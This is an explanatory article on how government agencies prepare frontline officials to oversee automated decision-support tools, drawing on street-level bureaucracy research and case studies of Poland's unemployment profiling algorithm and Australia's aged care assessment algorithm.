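# Preparing government agencies for automated decision support: planning, training, supervision and the discretion of frontline officials

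## Frontline discretion and what an agency must prepare

Automated decision support in government is the use of software to help officials decide individual cases, such as a claim for benefits, a report of child neglect or a request for job training. The software, known as a decision-support tool, gives the official a score, a category, a draft or a recommendation. Some tools apply fixed rules that people wrote, while others use machine learning to find patterns in past cases. Officials usually keep the formal power to decide differently, but whether that power has any practical effect depends largely on the agency's planning, training and supervision, and on whether it changed the officials' jobs.

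Frontline officials are public employees or contractors who deal with individual cases, such as caseworkers, job counsellors, assessors and call screeners. Discretion is their freedom, within the law, to choose between outcomes on the facts of a case. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, quote a 1969 definition under which discretion covers a choice among courses of "action and inaction". Inaction matters a good deal when officials use software, because an official who lets an output stand has also made a choice.

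### Why frontline officials have discretion

Most later writing on frontline discretion starts from *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky. Lipsky looked at teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and other public employees who deal directly with citizens, and argued that their decisions together make up the policy citizens actually receive. Legislators and senior administrators set benefit levels and eligibility categories, but a clerk decides whether an applicant fits a category.

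Lipsky gave three reasons why reformers rarely manage to remove this discretion. Many situations are too complicated to cover with written instructions. Many also call for a response to the particular person, since the public wants compassion and flexibility from its agencies as well as impartiality. Finally, discretion supports officials' self-regard and leads clients to believe that the official can help them. He did not think more rules would change much. The regulations of most welfare departments were encyclopedic and changed constantly, so staff could consistently apply only the most basic ones and had to pick among the rest.

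Officials also exercise discretion under rules that seem strict. For a time, American veterans' hospitals could treat outpatients only if they were awaiting admission and needed tests or other care first. Few patients on the pre-admission list were ever admitted. When the hospitals were allowed to treat outpatients openly, one hospital's list fell from 122 to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved straight to the new programme. Lipsky cautiously inferred that doctors had been putting patients on the pre-admission list so they could treat them as they thought right.

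Lack of time also shapes how officials use their discretion. Lawyers in publicly funded legal services might be responsible for 80 to 100 clients and be working actively for about a dozen. An observer of one criminal court found that it disposed of 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less. Lipsky argued that an official could probably respond flexibly to any single client but not to all of them, and so falls back on routines. Chang and Brewer (2022) stress that he traced discretion more to the way officials cope with the dilemmas of the job than to their own values and preferences.

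Routines also limit what an official finds out. Lipsky reported a study by Carl Hosticka of two legal services offices, where lawyers interviewed new clients by working through an intake form. In an average interview of 35 minutes, the lawyer interrupted the client 10.4 times and the client interrupted the lawyer 3.8 times. Clients kept trying to tell the story in their own order, but the lawyers kept returning to the form. An unusual fact was unlikely to come out if the form had no box for it. No computer was involved, so an agency that installs a decision-support tool in such an office is adding it to a process in which forms and haste already limit what lawyers learn.

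### How computers move discretion to designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) argues that computers reduce caseworkers' discretion and shift much of it to the people who design the software. The paper describes three kinds of agency. In a street-level bureaucracy, caseworkers decide and computers at most store records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through templates and programmed decision trees that leave them little choice. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from beginning to end, and staff maintain the systems, answer questions and deal with objections.

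Their main example is the Dutch system of student grants, which passed through all three stages. Officials once judged for themselves whether a student was gifted and poor enough, sometimes estimating the income of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts. The ministry brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print decisions. Printed decisions needed standard wording, which needed defined categories, which in turn needed a fixed set of facts, so each automated step pushed the agency to standardise the one before it. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's result. A 1986 law set out the assessment in such detail that staff only typed in forms, and a person looked at an application only if the student lodged an objection.

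Designers still had to decide what the law meant. They chose the definitions, made vague terms precise and settled how one process fed another. In the student grants system, an administrative court later rejected their interpretation of the rules on travel expenses. When a designer misreads a rule, the program gets every case of that kind wrong until someone corrects it, whereas a caseworker's misreading affects only some cases.

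The evidence for the claim comes mainly from student grants and traffic fines, so Bovens and Zouridis limited it to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under if-then rules. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. In an update, *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) found the pattern further advanced in such agencies. Computers made 77 percent of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and settled about 90 percent of some 11 million annual tax returns. Data analysts, who search the records for patterns such as signs of fraud, now held discretion alongside the programmers. In both systems, programmers had added to old software for so many years that even technical experts could not isolate its decision rules, which made the discretion that had passed to designers hard to locate.

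The update also reports contrary findings. Where the law is complex, officials can still steer a result through what they enter, much as the hospital doctors did. Zouridis and colleagues cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), who concluded that discretion in such agencies often stays with operational staff but is no longer visible, because the records show what an official decided but not how much judgment went into it. For tools that only advise, in fields such as child protection, the original claim probably holds in part, since designers choose the data, the categories and the thresholds, but the caseworker still talks to the family.

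### Three arrangements for one claim

Much depends on how an agency connects a tool to the decision. Suppose a law grants a rent supplement to anyone who earns less than 1,500 a month and tells the agency to count wages in the month in which the claimant earned them. A cleaner earns 1,000 a month. Her employer pays her March and April wages together in April, so the tax record shows nothing for March and 2,000 for April. The agency's software sorts income by payment date and finds her over the limit in April, although she has attached payslips that show 1,000 for each month.

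- The tool advises. The official's screen shows a recommendation to refuse. No letter goes out until the official enters a decision, and an official who reads the payslips can grant the supplement.
- The tool decides unless an official overrides it. The refusal takes effect after five working days unless someone opens the case and enters a different result. If the official is ill that week, or has 200 other cases, the cleaner loses the supplement.
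- The tool decides alone. The refusal goes out at once, and a person reads the payslips only if the cleaner objects.

An override is an official's decision to depart from the tool's output, and it is possible in the first two arrangements. The two differ in what happens if the official does nothing. Putri and Syahrina (2026), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, use a typology by the researcher Boos that makes the same distinctions but calls the three arrangements suggesting, offloading and superseding. It adds a fourth type, preparing, for software that only supplies information. Real systems fit these types fairly well. Officials in the Spanish region of Valencia use a program called SALER, which flags possible irregularities in public purchasing. Goldsmith and Yang report that the officials treat its alerts as starting points and remain free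 to reject them. Dutch speeding fines are an example of superseding, since cameras and computers issue them and a prosecutor sees the case only on appeal.

A tool that only advises officials on paper can still reduce their work to nominal review, in which a person signs off on an output but lacks the means to judge or change it. This happened to the student grants officials of the early 1980s. Automation bias, by contrast, is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other available information should raise doubt. It can affect an official who has every means to disagree, and how common it is among officials is a question for experiments. In the cleaner's case, an official who cannot open the payslips performs nominal review, while one who has them on the desk and trusts the screen anyway shows automation bias. The agency's log would look the same in both situations, and also if the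 tool had been right, so the agency can learn little from a low override rate until someone checks the cases.

Partial automation may carry a risk of its own. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems, programs that apply coded legal rules, fully supported the work. Most errors occurred where the program covered only some of the questions and officials relied on it for the rest. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that the screen-level agency, where an official and a program each handle part of a case, might be the worst of their three types for the rule of law. They raise this only as a possibility, in a footnote, and one study of expert systems can support little more than that. But most of the tools that agencies now give caseworkers divide the work this way.

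### Four conditions and four tasks

Discretion is meaningful when an official has the authority, knowledge, time and backing to use it, so that a different judgment can change the outcome. Laws in several jurisdictions set their own tests of meaningful human involvement, which may differ from these four conditions. An agency prepares for each condition through a different task. Planning settles authority, training gives knowledge, role redesign gives time, and supervision gives backing. No study proposes this matching, which this reference uses to organize the cases from Poland, Australia and the United States. The tasks overlap in practice, because an agency must plan for the hours that role redesign will require.

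Both the law and the software have to let officials override a decision. Under the older Dutch procedure for traffic offences, a prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing. After the procedure changed in 1990, the law no longer allowed this, and the new collection agency had no way to do it. Software alone can also prevent a full correction. In the Dutch benefit and tax systems, Zouridis and colleagues found that staff sometimes could not delete a retracted decision once the system had stored it as a code, and could only attach a note that it was wrong. During planning, an agency can still ask who may override a decision, on what grounds, and whether the correction will reach every other office that uses the data. Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliaments to see such choices before officials automate a new rule. They also recommended hardship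 clauses, which let an agency depart from a rule when its result is plainly unjust.

In the cleaner's case, the official needs to know that the software sorts income by date of payment. An official who has learned only how to operate it has no reason to look for late wages when one month shows no income and the next shows double. The official also needs to know the law well enough to see when the tool has departed from it, and agencies can lose that expertise. Staff at the Dutch collection agency entered data, verified addresses and handled payments, but made no legal assessments.

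Officials' jobs have to change to give them time to check cases, because reading payslips takes longer than accepting a refusal. Automation can obscure this need for time. If software settles the simple claims, officials receive the ones it can't settle, and a caseload target set when they handled both easy and hard claims will be too high. Agencies that count on a tool to save staff hours therefore have to decide how many of those hours to put back into the remaining cases. Lipsky doubted that relief from routine tasks would by itself improve dealings with clients, since demand tends to rise to meet the service an agency supplies.

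Backing means that a superior will support a reasoned override, even if it turns out badly. Lipsky observed that managers tend to press for quantity because they find the quality of a service hard to measure. He also observed that they control recommendations for promotion, work assignments and days off. Officials notice what managers use these to reward. If an override needs a written justification and a second signature while an acceptance needs one click, the agency has made agreement easier, whatever its written policy on professional judgment. A supervisor can correct this by reviewing some acceptances as closely as overrides.

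### The case against more discretion

Discretion also lets officials treat similar cases differently and act on prejudice. The old Dutch grants office gave women less than men because it reasoned that a girl could sew her own clothes. Its head once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

Lipsky's book contains a more systematic example. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, began requiring staff to offer applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees wanted to keep serving their traditional clients, elderly poor white people who lived in the better projects. They told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and found their files while other applicants' files stayed lost. Some project managers did not report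 vacancies or showed unwelcome applicants only the worst flats. The plan failed, partly because overwork left nobody time to enforce the controls. The lack of time that keeps a conscientious official from helping an unusual claimant also protected officials who discriminated.

Zouridis and colleagues accept much of this argument. They judge that automation has made large agencies faster and more equitable, and that the biases of individual officials no longer affect who receives a benefit, but that people with unusual circumstances fare worse. However, automation can preserve a bias that a whole office shares. The lower grant for women was an informal code of the whole office, and a programmer could have written it into the software, which would then have applied it to every woman. A court can at least strike down a written rule, if someone can find it in the program.

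Goldsmith and Yang describe a general trade-off in which fitting decisions to circumstances makes it harder for auditors to hold officials to a common standard. The acceptable amount of variation depends on the work. Putri and Syahrina reviewed 21 empirical studies from 2020 to 2025 and found that automation curtailed discretion most in employment services, where decisions were already highly standardised, and least in policing. This ranking is tentative because the findings on policing and courts each rest on a single study.

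An agency can therefore let officials decide some questions but not others. It might let them count the cleaner's wages in the month she earned them, provided they record a reason each time, but forbid them to waive the income limit for a claimant because they like her.

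## Poland: job counsellors who could change the computer's category and rarely did

From 2014 to 2019, Polish labour offices used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which limited the kinds of help they could apply for. After a job counsellor interviewed someone, the program recommended a category. The counsellor could accept or change it, so on paper the tool only advised. Counsellors changed only 0.58 percent of recommendations, according to the figure usually given. They also chose how to record the answers used in the calculation. The figure excludes whatever they did at that stage, so it can't show on its own that their review was nominal.

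### Three categories and the help they opened

The Ministry of Labour and Social Policy began work on profiling in 2012, when registered unemployment stood at 13.4 percent and money for training, internships and subsidised jobs was short. Fewer than 13 of every 100 registered people received such help in 2011, according to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025). The law named priority groups, but these covered about 90 percent of the unemployed, so counsellors largely chose whom to help. The ministry had no direct authority over the employment offices, which belonged to local governments, but it proposed laws and developed the offices' software.

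A 2014 statute created three "profiles of assistance". Each profile had its own time limit for the action plan that a counsellor drew up with the unemployed person (Flaszyńska 2020, *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*).

| Profile | Intended for | Help available | Longest action plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Active people likely to find work | Job placement, and some other services if justified, such as a grant to start a business | 180 days |
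| II | People who needed support | Every form of help in the statute, if the office had the money | 540 days |
| III | People far from the labour market | Special programmes and outsourced services, if the office offered any | 720 days |

People in profile II could lose all their entitlements if they did not cooperate. Those in profile III had no duty to look for work, but few offices ran the programmes meant for them. According to Flaszyńska's figures from the offices' software, referrals to internships made up 9.9 percent of the help given in profile II and 0.8 percent in profile III. More than half of the help in profile III consisted of talks with a counsellor, career advice and information.

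Ministry officials and staff from eight labour offices wrote the questionnaire together. They chose the questions, the possible answers and the points for each answer through discussion, without statistical analysis at that stage, and tested the result in 24 offices in 2013. A statistician then adjusted the formula so that 60 percent of people would fall into profile II and 20 percent into each of the other two. In 2015 the ministry quietly changed the targets to 70 percent for profile II and 15 percent for each of the others, which it expected to affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed. Sources disagree on the resulting shares. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* gives 2 percent for profile I, 65 percent for profile II and 33 percent for profile III, while Flaszyńska puts profile II at about 80 percent on average.

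The statute required a profile to suit the person's needs, and it mentioned no quotas. Bovens and Zouridis expected discretion to pass to programmers and analysts, but in Poland the ministry's own officials kept most of it. These officials had settled most of the algorithm before the ministry published a draft of the law. When counsellors considered whether a profile fitted the person's needs, they were judging something that nobody had designed the formula to measure.

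### One interview, from questions to category

The questionnaire had 24 questions. In a hypothetical case, a man registers after losing his job and then his flat. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) describes the steps, including how counsellors dealt with homelessness.

The program fills in eight answers from records the office already holds. They cover the jobseeker's age, sex, education, work experience, languages, any disability, length of unemployment, and whether the jobseeker has refused job offers or missed appointments.

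The counsellor asks the other 16 questions and decides how to introduce them. One unemployed man told the researchers that his counsellor had just started asking, and that he did not know which profile he had or what the profiles were. The ministry advised counsellors in its handbook to conceal the questionnaire because it expected people to give false answers to get services. The questions therefore sound open-ended, although the counsellor has a fixed list of answers on her screen.

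She asks what makes it difficult for him to take up work, and he says he has no home. The list of 22 answers includes health restrictions, care for children and too much competition, but not homelessness or a criminal record. Counsellors told the researchers that they might tick "too much competition" if they thought the missing address was the only obstacle, or "lack of job-seeking skills" if the person was dirty. They might ask further questions until the person mentioned something on the list, such as an illness. Or they might make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the program calculated.

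The counsellor then asks what he is ready to do to improve his chances. He says he would move to another town if the wages covered the rent. The list of answers includes moving but doesn't let her record a condition, so she has to decide whether his answer counts. The handbook treated every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a good sign. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out, one of those answers was being willing to work without a contract, which conflicts with the Polish Labour Code.

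Once every question has an answer, the program assigns 0 to 8 points for each answer or combination of answers. More points mean the ministry considered the person harder to employ. Each score counts towards one of two dimensions. "Distance from the labour market" reflects factors such as age, education, disability and time without work, while "readiness to enter or return to the labour market" reflects the person's job search, availability and reasons for registering. The program then adds up the points, multiplies them by fixed coefficients, compares the result with fixed boundaries and recommends a profile.

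If the system recommends profile III, the counsellor can accept this without giving a reason. To change it, she has to type a justification, and she sees a reminder highlighted in green that the system records all changes. The man can't see which answers she ticked, so he can't correct them.

The counsellor could therefore have affected the outcome when she worded a question, picked an answer or saw the result, but only a change at the last stage counts as an override.

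### How often counsellors changed the profile

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska take the figure of 0.58 percent from a letter the ministry sent to the directors of labour offices in 2015. They also report that 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. The two figures are compatible because in 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and 0.58 percent of 234 is between one and two people. Many counsellors had changed a profile, but few can have done it often.

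Other sources give somewhat different rates. Niklas's 2019 article for AlgorithmWatch, *Poland*, cites early statistics of just under 1 percent. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur say only that corrections stayed below 4 percent, citing *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska 2022), which drew on ministry evaluations running to the third quarter of 2016. The 0.58 percent figure is therefore best treated as an early one. The rate may have risen later, but all these sources put it below 4 percent.

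### Why they rarely did so

Lack of time is the best documented reason counsellors rarely changed the category. According to the ministry's statistics, the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less. Researchers who visited one understaffed office soon after the launch found counsellors interviewing 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each, which fills a working day. The reform had added this work without adding staff, so a counsellor who stopped to write a justification for a change had less time for the next person in the queue.

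AlgorithmWatch reports that counsellors also feared repercussions from their superiors if someone later questioned a decision. The ministry could inspect every change and its justification, so an unsure counsellor was safer keeping the category the program had assigned.

The ministry's guidance to counsellors also favoured the computer's category. Policy-makers presented the score as objective and counsellors' assessments as subjective. The handbook did allow changes, for instance when a counsellor sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and his answers. That guidance helps a counsellor who suspects someone of lying more than one who believes the person is honest and thinks the formula has misjudged him. An internal ministry document from 2015 also described the reduction in differences between employees' decisions, which it attributed to the algorithm's prompts, as an achievement.

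The evidence for trust in the score is weaker. Using interviews, documents and statistics, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 labour offices, reported by Flaszyńska, 44.6 percent said profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and 80.1 percent wanted the rules changed. The respondents were offices, so the answers may reflect managers' views more than counsellors'.

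Some counsellors had reasons to accept a category they might have questioned. Offices that got a high share of their clients into work received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses. One senior manager told staff to "pick raisins", meaning they should give places to people who were sure to succeed. Counsellors in one office met people in profile II as often as once a week and people in profile III as rarely as twice a year. One of them said it was a big plus that she did not have to take care of people in profile III. Moving someone from profile III to profile II would have given her extra meetings with a client who was unlikely to improve the office's figures.

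### Four groups of influences

Laboratory studies of automation bias look for the cause of such behaviour in how people think. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that this research has neglected the circumstances in which officials work. She built a framework from studies of street-level bureaucracy and human-computer interaction, and applied it to the Polish tool using both qualitative and quantitative evidence. She found that factors related to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology shaped how well frontline staff could oversee the algorithm. Other research on the Polish offices offers examples of all four kinds of factor.

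The ministry's policy was ambiguous. The ministry wanted counsellors to make the final decision, but it also wanted every office to apply the same criteria. A counsellor who changed a profile served the first aim but undermined the second, and could not know which aim a superior would care about.

Organisational factors include caseloads, managers and the rooms used for interviews. Counsellors often held interviews in open-plan or shared offices, although the law required privacy. People are less likely to mention an addiction or a criminal record there, and a counsellor who doesn't know about it has no grounds for changing the category the program assigned.

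Professionalism concerns how counsellors understand their own responsibility. Niklas found that this differed among counsellors who used the same program under the same national rules. Many treated the computer's decision as final, while others used the profile as one part of a broader diagnosis. Some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted.

Technology covers the design of the screen and the questionnaire, such as the green warning about changes and the fixed list of answers with no option for homelessness.

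If the framework is right, a course on automation bias alone would not have prepared the Polish offices. Counsellors who had learned to distrust the score would still have had about 20 seconds for each question, and their managers would still have pursued the bonus.

### What the override rate leaves open

Many counsellors probably let results stand because they agreed with them, at least for profile III. Labour office staff widely believed that people in this profile had registered only for the free health insurance that came with unemployed status. The belief had some basis, since Flaszyńska reports that 41.24 percent of those who registered in the first half of 2019 gave insurance as their main reason. Labour office staff had also helped write the questionnaire, so it contained some of their own assumptions about who deserved help.

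Counsellors who disagreed could also act before the program produced a result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur note that they sometimes influenced the recommendation through the data they entered, and the 2022 study describes counsellors who worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. Jorna and Wagenaar had described this hidden discretion in other agencies. Flaszyńska writes that after the questionnaire began to circulate on the internet, some unemployed people also chose answers that would put them in profile III so that the office would lose interest in them.

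Offices with the same override rate can differ widely in how often counsellors disagree with the program and what they do about it. Consider two hypothetical offices that each hold 1,000 interviews and change six results, an override rate of 0.6 percent. In the first, counsellors disagreed with the program six times and changed the profile each time. In the second, they expected or saw a wrong result 200 times. They chose answers to avoid it in 100 of these cases, accepted it against their own judgment in 94 and changed it openly in six.

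The Polish records are not enough to distinguish these offices. They contain the answers that counsellors ticked, the profile, and a justification if the counsellor changed it, but not what the unemployed person said. When the minister responsible for labour later argued in court against a right of appeal, one of his reasons was that an appeal body would have to assess an unrecorded conversation. Without a recording, nobody could check whether a ticked answer was a fair summary, a guess or a deliberate adjustment. The written justifications cover only the few cases in which counsellors changed the profile.

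A counsellor who spends four minutes with a stranger and has 16 questions to complete can hardly form an independent view of that person's prospects. Many acceptances of the computer's category therefore probably involved no real judgment, but interview length is only indirect evidence and can't show how many. Counsellors may also have known some clients for years and skipped questions because they already had the answers.

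An agency that wants to know more has to collect different data. It could ask counsellors to enter their own category before the program displays its result, and then count the disagreements that never become overrides. It could also have a second counsellor interview a sample of the same people without seeing the first set of answers, to find out how much the category depended on how the counsellor recorded them. Neither method would establish which category was right. A high override rate would not necessarily be a good sign either, because in an office that favoured the people who were easiest to place, more changes might have meant more help for those who needed it least.

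Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska concluded in 2018 that counsellors had "meaningful discretionary power" over the final category. Counsellors certainly influenced it, but a counsellor who steers the answers has to hide her reasons, so a supervisor can't support a good decision or correct a prejudiced one. The agency also learns nothing from the decision. Each time a counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless man, the ministry received a false statistic and no sign that its list lacked a suitable answer.

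### The audit, the ruling and the end of profiling

The ministry kept the algorithm secret until an administrative court ruled in 2016 that it was public information. Fundacja Panoptykon, the digital rights organisation that had sought the algorithm's release, also wanted unemployed people to have a right to appeal against their category. In December 2016 the Polish ombudsman challenged the lack of this right before the Constitutional Tribunal, and also objected to how the government had regulated the use of personal data.

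On 6 June 2018 the Tribunal unanimously struck down the provision that had let the minister set the rules of profiling by regulation, because rules on collecting personal data about citizens belonged in a statute (Trybunał Konstytucyjny, *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16*, 2018). The provision was to lapse 12 months after the judgment was published. The Tribunal rejected the ombudsman's complaint about the lack of an appeal, holding that the constitution did not require a separate means of challenging a profile. The minister had argued that a person could ask the office for a new profile, but this would have meant another interview with the same hidden list of answers. Refusing was hardly an option either, since anyone who did not consent to profiling lost the status of an unemployed person.

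The judgment therefore did not depend on whether counsellors could use their power to disagree. The Supreme Audit Office (Najwyższa Izba Kontroli) came closer to that question in a 2019 audit report. According to Flaszyńska's summary, the auditors found that in most of the offices they visited, unemployed people had trouble understanding some questions and the suggested answers could be interpreted in different ways, which could lead to the wrong profile. They also concluded that compulsory profiling prevented individual treatment and equal access to help. AlgorithmWatch adds that the auditors saw a risk of discrimination, since the rules scored women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III.

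Parliament abolished profiling by an act of 26 April 2019, and offices stopped assigning profiles on 15 June, about half a year earlier than AlgorithmWatch had expected. Flaszyńska names the judgment and the ministry's evaluation as the main reasons, alongside criticism from the auditors, the ombudsman, the data protection authority and civil society groups. Counsellors could now offer any unemployed person any form of help in the statute, and had to draw up an individual action plan within 60 days of registration.

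The questionnaire remained as an optional aid. After consulting labour offices, the ministry simplified it and removed the requirement to calculate a score, but kept the formula for the two scales. It also let counsellors enter answers as text, so they could record, for example, that a client was homeless.

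## Australia: aged care assessors barred from changing the funding level

Since 1 November 2025, Australia's aged care assessors have had no power to change the level of home support that an algorithm calculates from their answers. Their software still has an override function, but on 31 October the federal health department told them not to use it to change a person's level. The Polish counsellors, by contrast, had a formal power to change the computer's category, though they rarely used it. Complaints followed in Australia, and in October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, found that the department had run the system unreasonably.

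### From an interview to a funding level

The Integrated Assessment Tool is a digital questionnaire that uses two algorithms. One sets a person's funding level for help at home and the other sets their priority in the queue. The funding comes from Support at Home, a programme that began with the new Aged Care Act on 1 November 2025 and pays for services such as physiotherapy, cleaning and gardening.

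A hypothetical 82-year-old woman walks badly and has begun to forget her medicines. An assessor from an organisation contracted by the department interviews her and enters the answers. The questionnaire includes 11 clinically validated tests, such as tests of mobility and memory, and assessors use those relevant to the person's condition.

The classification algorithm then works in three layers. Officials describe them in *Dot points on override* (2026), a file of internal documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law. The first layer covers what the woman can do for herself. The second covers how well she already gets the help she needs, perhaps from a daughter who cooks for her. The third adds "compounding factors", which make her situation more complex than that of someone with similar abilities and help. Regression equations,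 a kind of statistical formula, weight these factors.

The result is no ongoing home support, entry-level help under a separate programme, or one of eight Support at Home levels. Level 1 is worth A$10,731 a year and level 8 A$78,106, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level can change a person's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

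An assessment delegate, who has the legal power to approve services, then signs the decision. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care assessor portal user guide 10* (2026) restricts delegates without clinical qualifications to entry-level support, equipment and home modifications. Only a clinical delegate can approve the higher levels, and neither kind of delegate can change the level the algorithm produced. The table shows how the work is divided, based on the department's file and SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), a French report on the system.

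| Question | Who or what settles it | Can an assessor or delegate depart from the algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility and funding level for ongoing home support | Classification algorithm | No |
| Priority for Support at Home | Priority algorithm | No |
| Short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care | Assessor recommends, delegate approves | Yes, through the override function |
| Permanent residential care | Assessor recommends, delegate approves | Yes, if the assessor does not also recommend ongoing home support |
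| Contents of the support plan | Assessor and the older person | Yes, within the limits of the result |

Suppose the algorithm puts the woman at level 3 and the assessor believes she needs level 4. If the assessor recorded an answer wrongly, a delegate can ask for a correction within 42 days of the decision. If every answer is right, the assessor has to accept level 3. In effect, the algorithm alone determines the level. A delegate signs the decision, but this review is nominal, and more time or training would not change that.

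An assessor who felt sure that level 3 was wrong could still influence the result by recording the woman's memory as worse than it seemed, much as some Polish counsellors influenced their program's results. How often Australian assessors do this is unknown.

### The 2023 trial and the consultants' advice

In 2021 a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety, recommended that the government replace its separate assessment programmes with one process. The department developed the new questionnaire and began a three-month trial in April 2023. Assessors completed 22,002 assessments to give the department data for a classification system.

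Taylor Fry, a consultancy, then reviewed the trial data for the department to check whether they were complete and reliable enough to build a classification on. It did not examine the model. Fewer than 3 percent of participants took the incontinence tests or the depression scale, probably because few met the criteria for them. Assessors also rarely used the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department wrote to them about the tests' importance.

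Assessors need training even when they cannot change the funding level. If an assessor skips the memory test, the algorithm may have little to indicate that a person needs someone to check their medicines. When nobody can correct the level afterwards, an assessor's skill can affect it only during the interview.

Taylor Fry said it was prudent to run a classification system for a period without letting it directly affect funding before putting it fully into use. An important consideration in its opinion was that a person might still make the final funding decision. Its brief did not cover whether the system would work well enough without that person, and it urged the department to validate the data further.

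The department followed part of this advice. The tool launched in July 2024, 16 months before Support at Home began, according to SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026). The department later said more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 had informed changes to the classification algorithm, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). But Aged Care Guide reports that a Senate hearing revealed the department had never trialled the algorithm before the rollout.

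Both accounts can be true. The department tested the questions and collected answers to them for more than a year, but it apparently did not run the final algorithm, under the final legal criteria, alongside assessors' own decisions. In such a trial, assessors would have chosen a level for each person before seeing the algorithm's, and clinicians would have examined the cases where the two differed.

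Such a comparison would have tested whether the algorithm sets funding systematically lower than experts would, a possibility the Hindustan Times article raises. According to the article, the designers based the levels on experts' estimates, made from people's answers, of how much support they would need. The article calls this second best to recording the services people actually needed and how they fared. The 11 tests each have an error rate, and the errors compound when the algorithm combines them.

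### One day's notice

Officials were still working on the override in the second half of October 2025. On 14 October they settled a summary of the law, in which they wrote that delegates must follow the criteria in the rules when deciding a person's level. On 19 October an official commented that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". No one explains the phrase in the released emails, and the department withheld parts of the exchange under the exemption for legal advice.

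The department issued version 8.1 of its assessment manual on 31 October, the day before the new Act took effect. In the accompanying notice, it limited the override to short-term care and residential care, and told assessors not to use it to change an ongoing home support level, for example from level 3 to level 4.

Officials also prepared talking points for telephone calls to the assessment organisations. These presented the change as a clarification that followed clear legal guidance. One of the questions officials expected was blunter, and began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments, and that assessors used their clinical judgement when completing the questionnaire. Another was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. They could not, but officials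 suggested that assessors consider the culturally appropriate tests in the questionnaire.

The department planned to hold a "brief meeting" with operational managers in the week beginning Monday 3 November, and then to provide further material for a network of lead educators. Assessors with appointments that Monday morning might have had only the manual and a message from their employer as guidance. They also had to explain to clients why they could not change a result, and that clients had 28 days to ask for a review.

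Assessment organisations were already busy, with about 113,150 people waiting an average of 53.5 days for an assessment in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. The software was also not fully ready, so delegates without clinical qualifications had to use an offline workaround to record their decisions until 29 June 2026.

The department planned to monitor overrides regularly from 1 November and to raise any that broke the guidance with the assessors' employers through contract management. It promised to be supportive and educational while everyone adjusted. The employers' five-year contracts are together worth A$1.5 billion, so they had good reason to discourage overrides even before the department objected to any.

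The department also said it would monitor the algorithm's results and welcomed feedback. It could have learned more by letting assessors record the level they would have chosen, without changing the one the person received. That would have stayed within the legal limit and given the department a running count of how often assessors disagreed with the algorithm, which the Polish ministry never had.

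### Requests for review and a bill to restore the override

By late March 2026, about 800 people had formally asked for a review of their assessment, according to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*. Media reports described older people whose funding fell after reassessment even though their needs had increased. According to later figures in Aged Care Guide, reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 requests had no legal standing.

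Reviewers changed 59 percent of the 224 decisions they ruled on. The rate is high, but people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case. The rate also does not show that the algorithm was at fault. If reviewers had to apply the same criteria as delegates, they could change a funding level only by correcting the interview answers, so the mistakes would have been in the interviews.

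Some complaints were about waiting times. SocialMag describes a family facing a wait of ten to eleven months for their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs. An assessor who disagreed with her place in the queue could not change it, just as they could not change the funding level.

On 9 February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, in federal parliament whether his reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, 2026). In April the Ombudsman announced an investigation. The Australian Human Rights Commission called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

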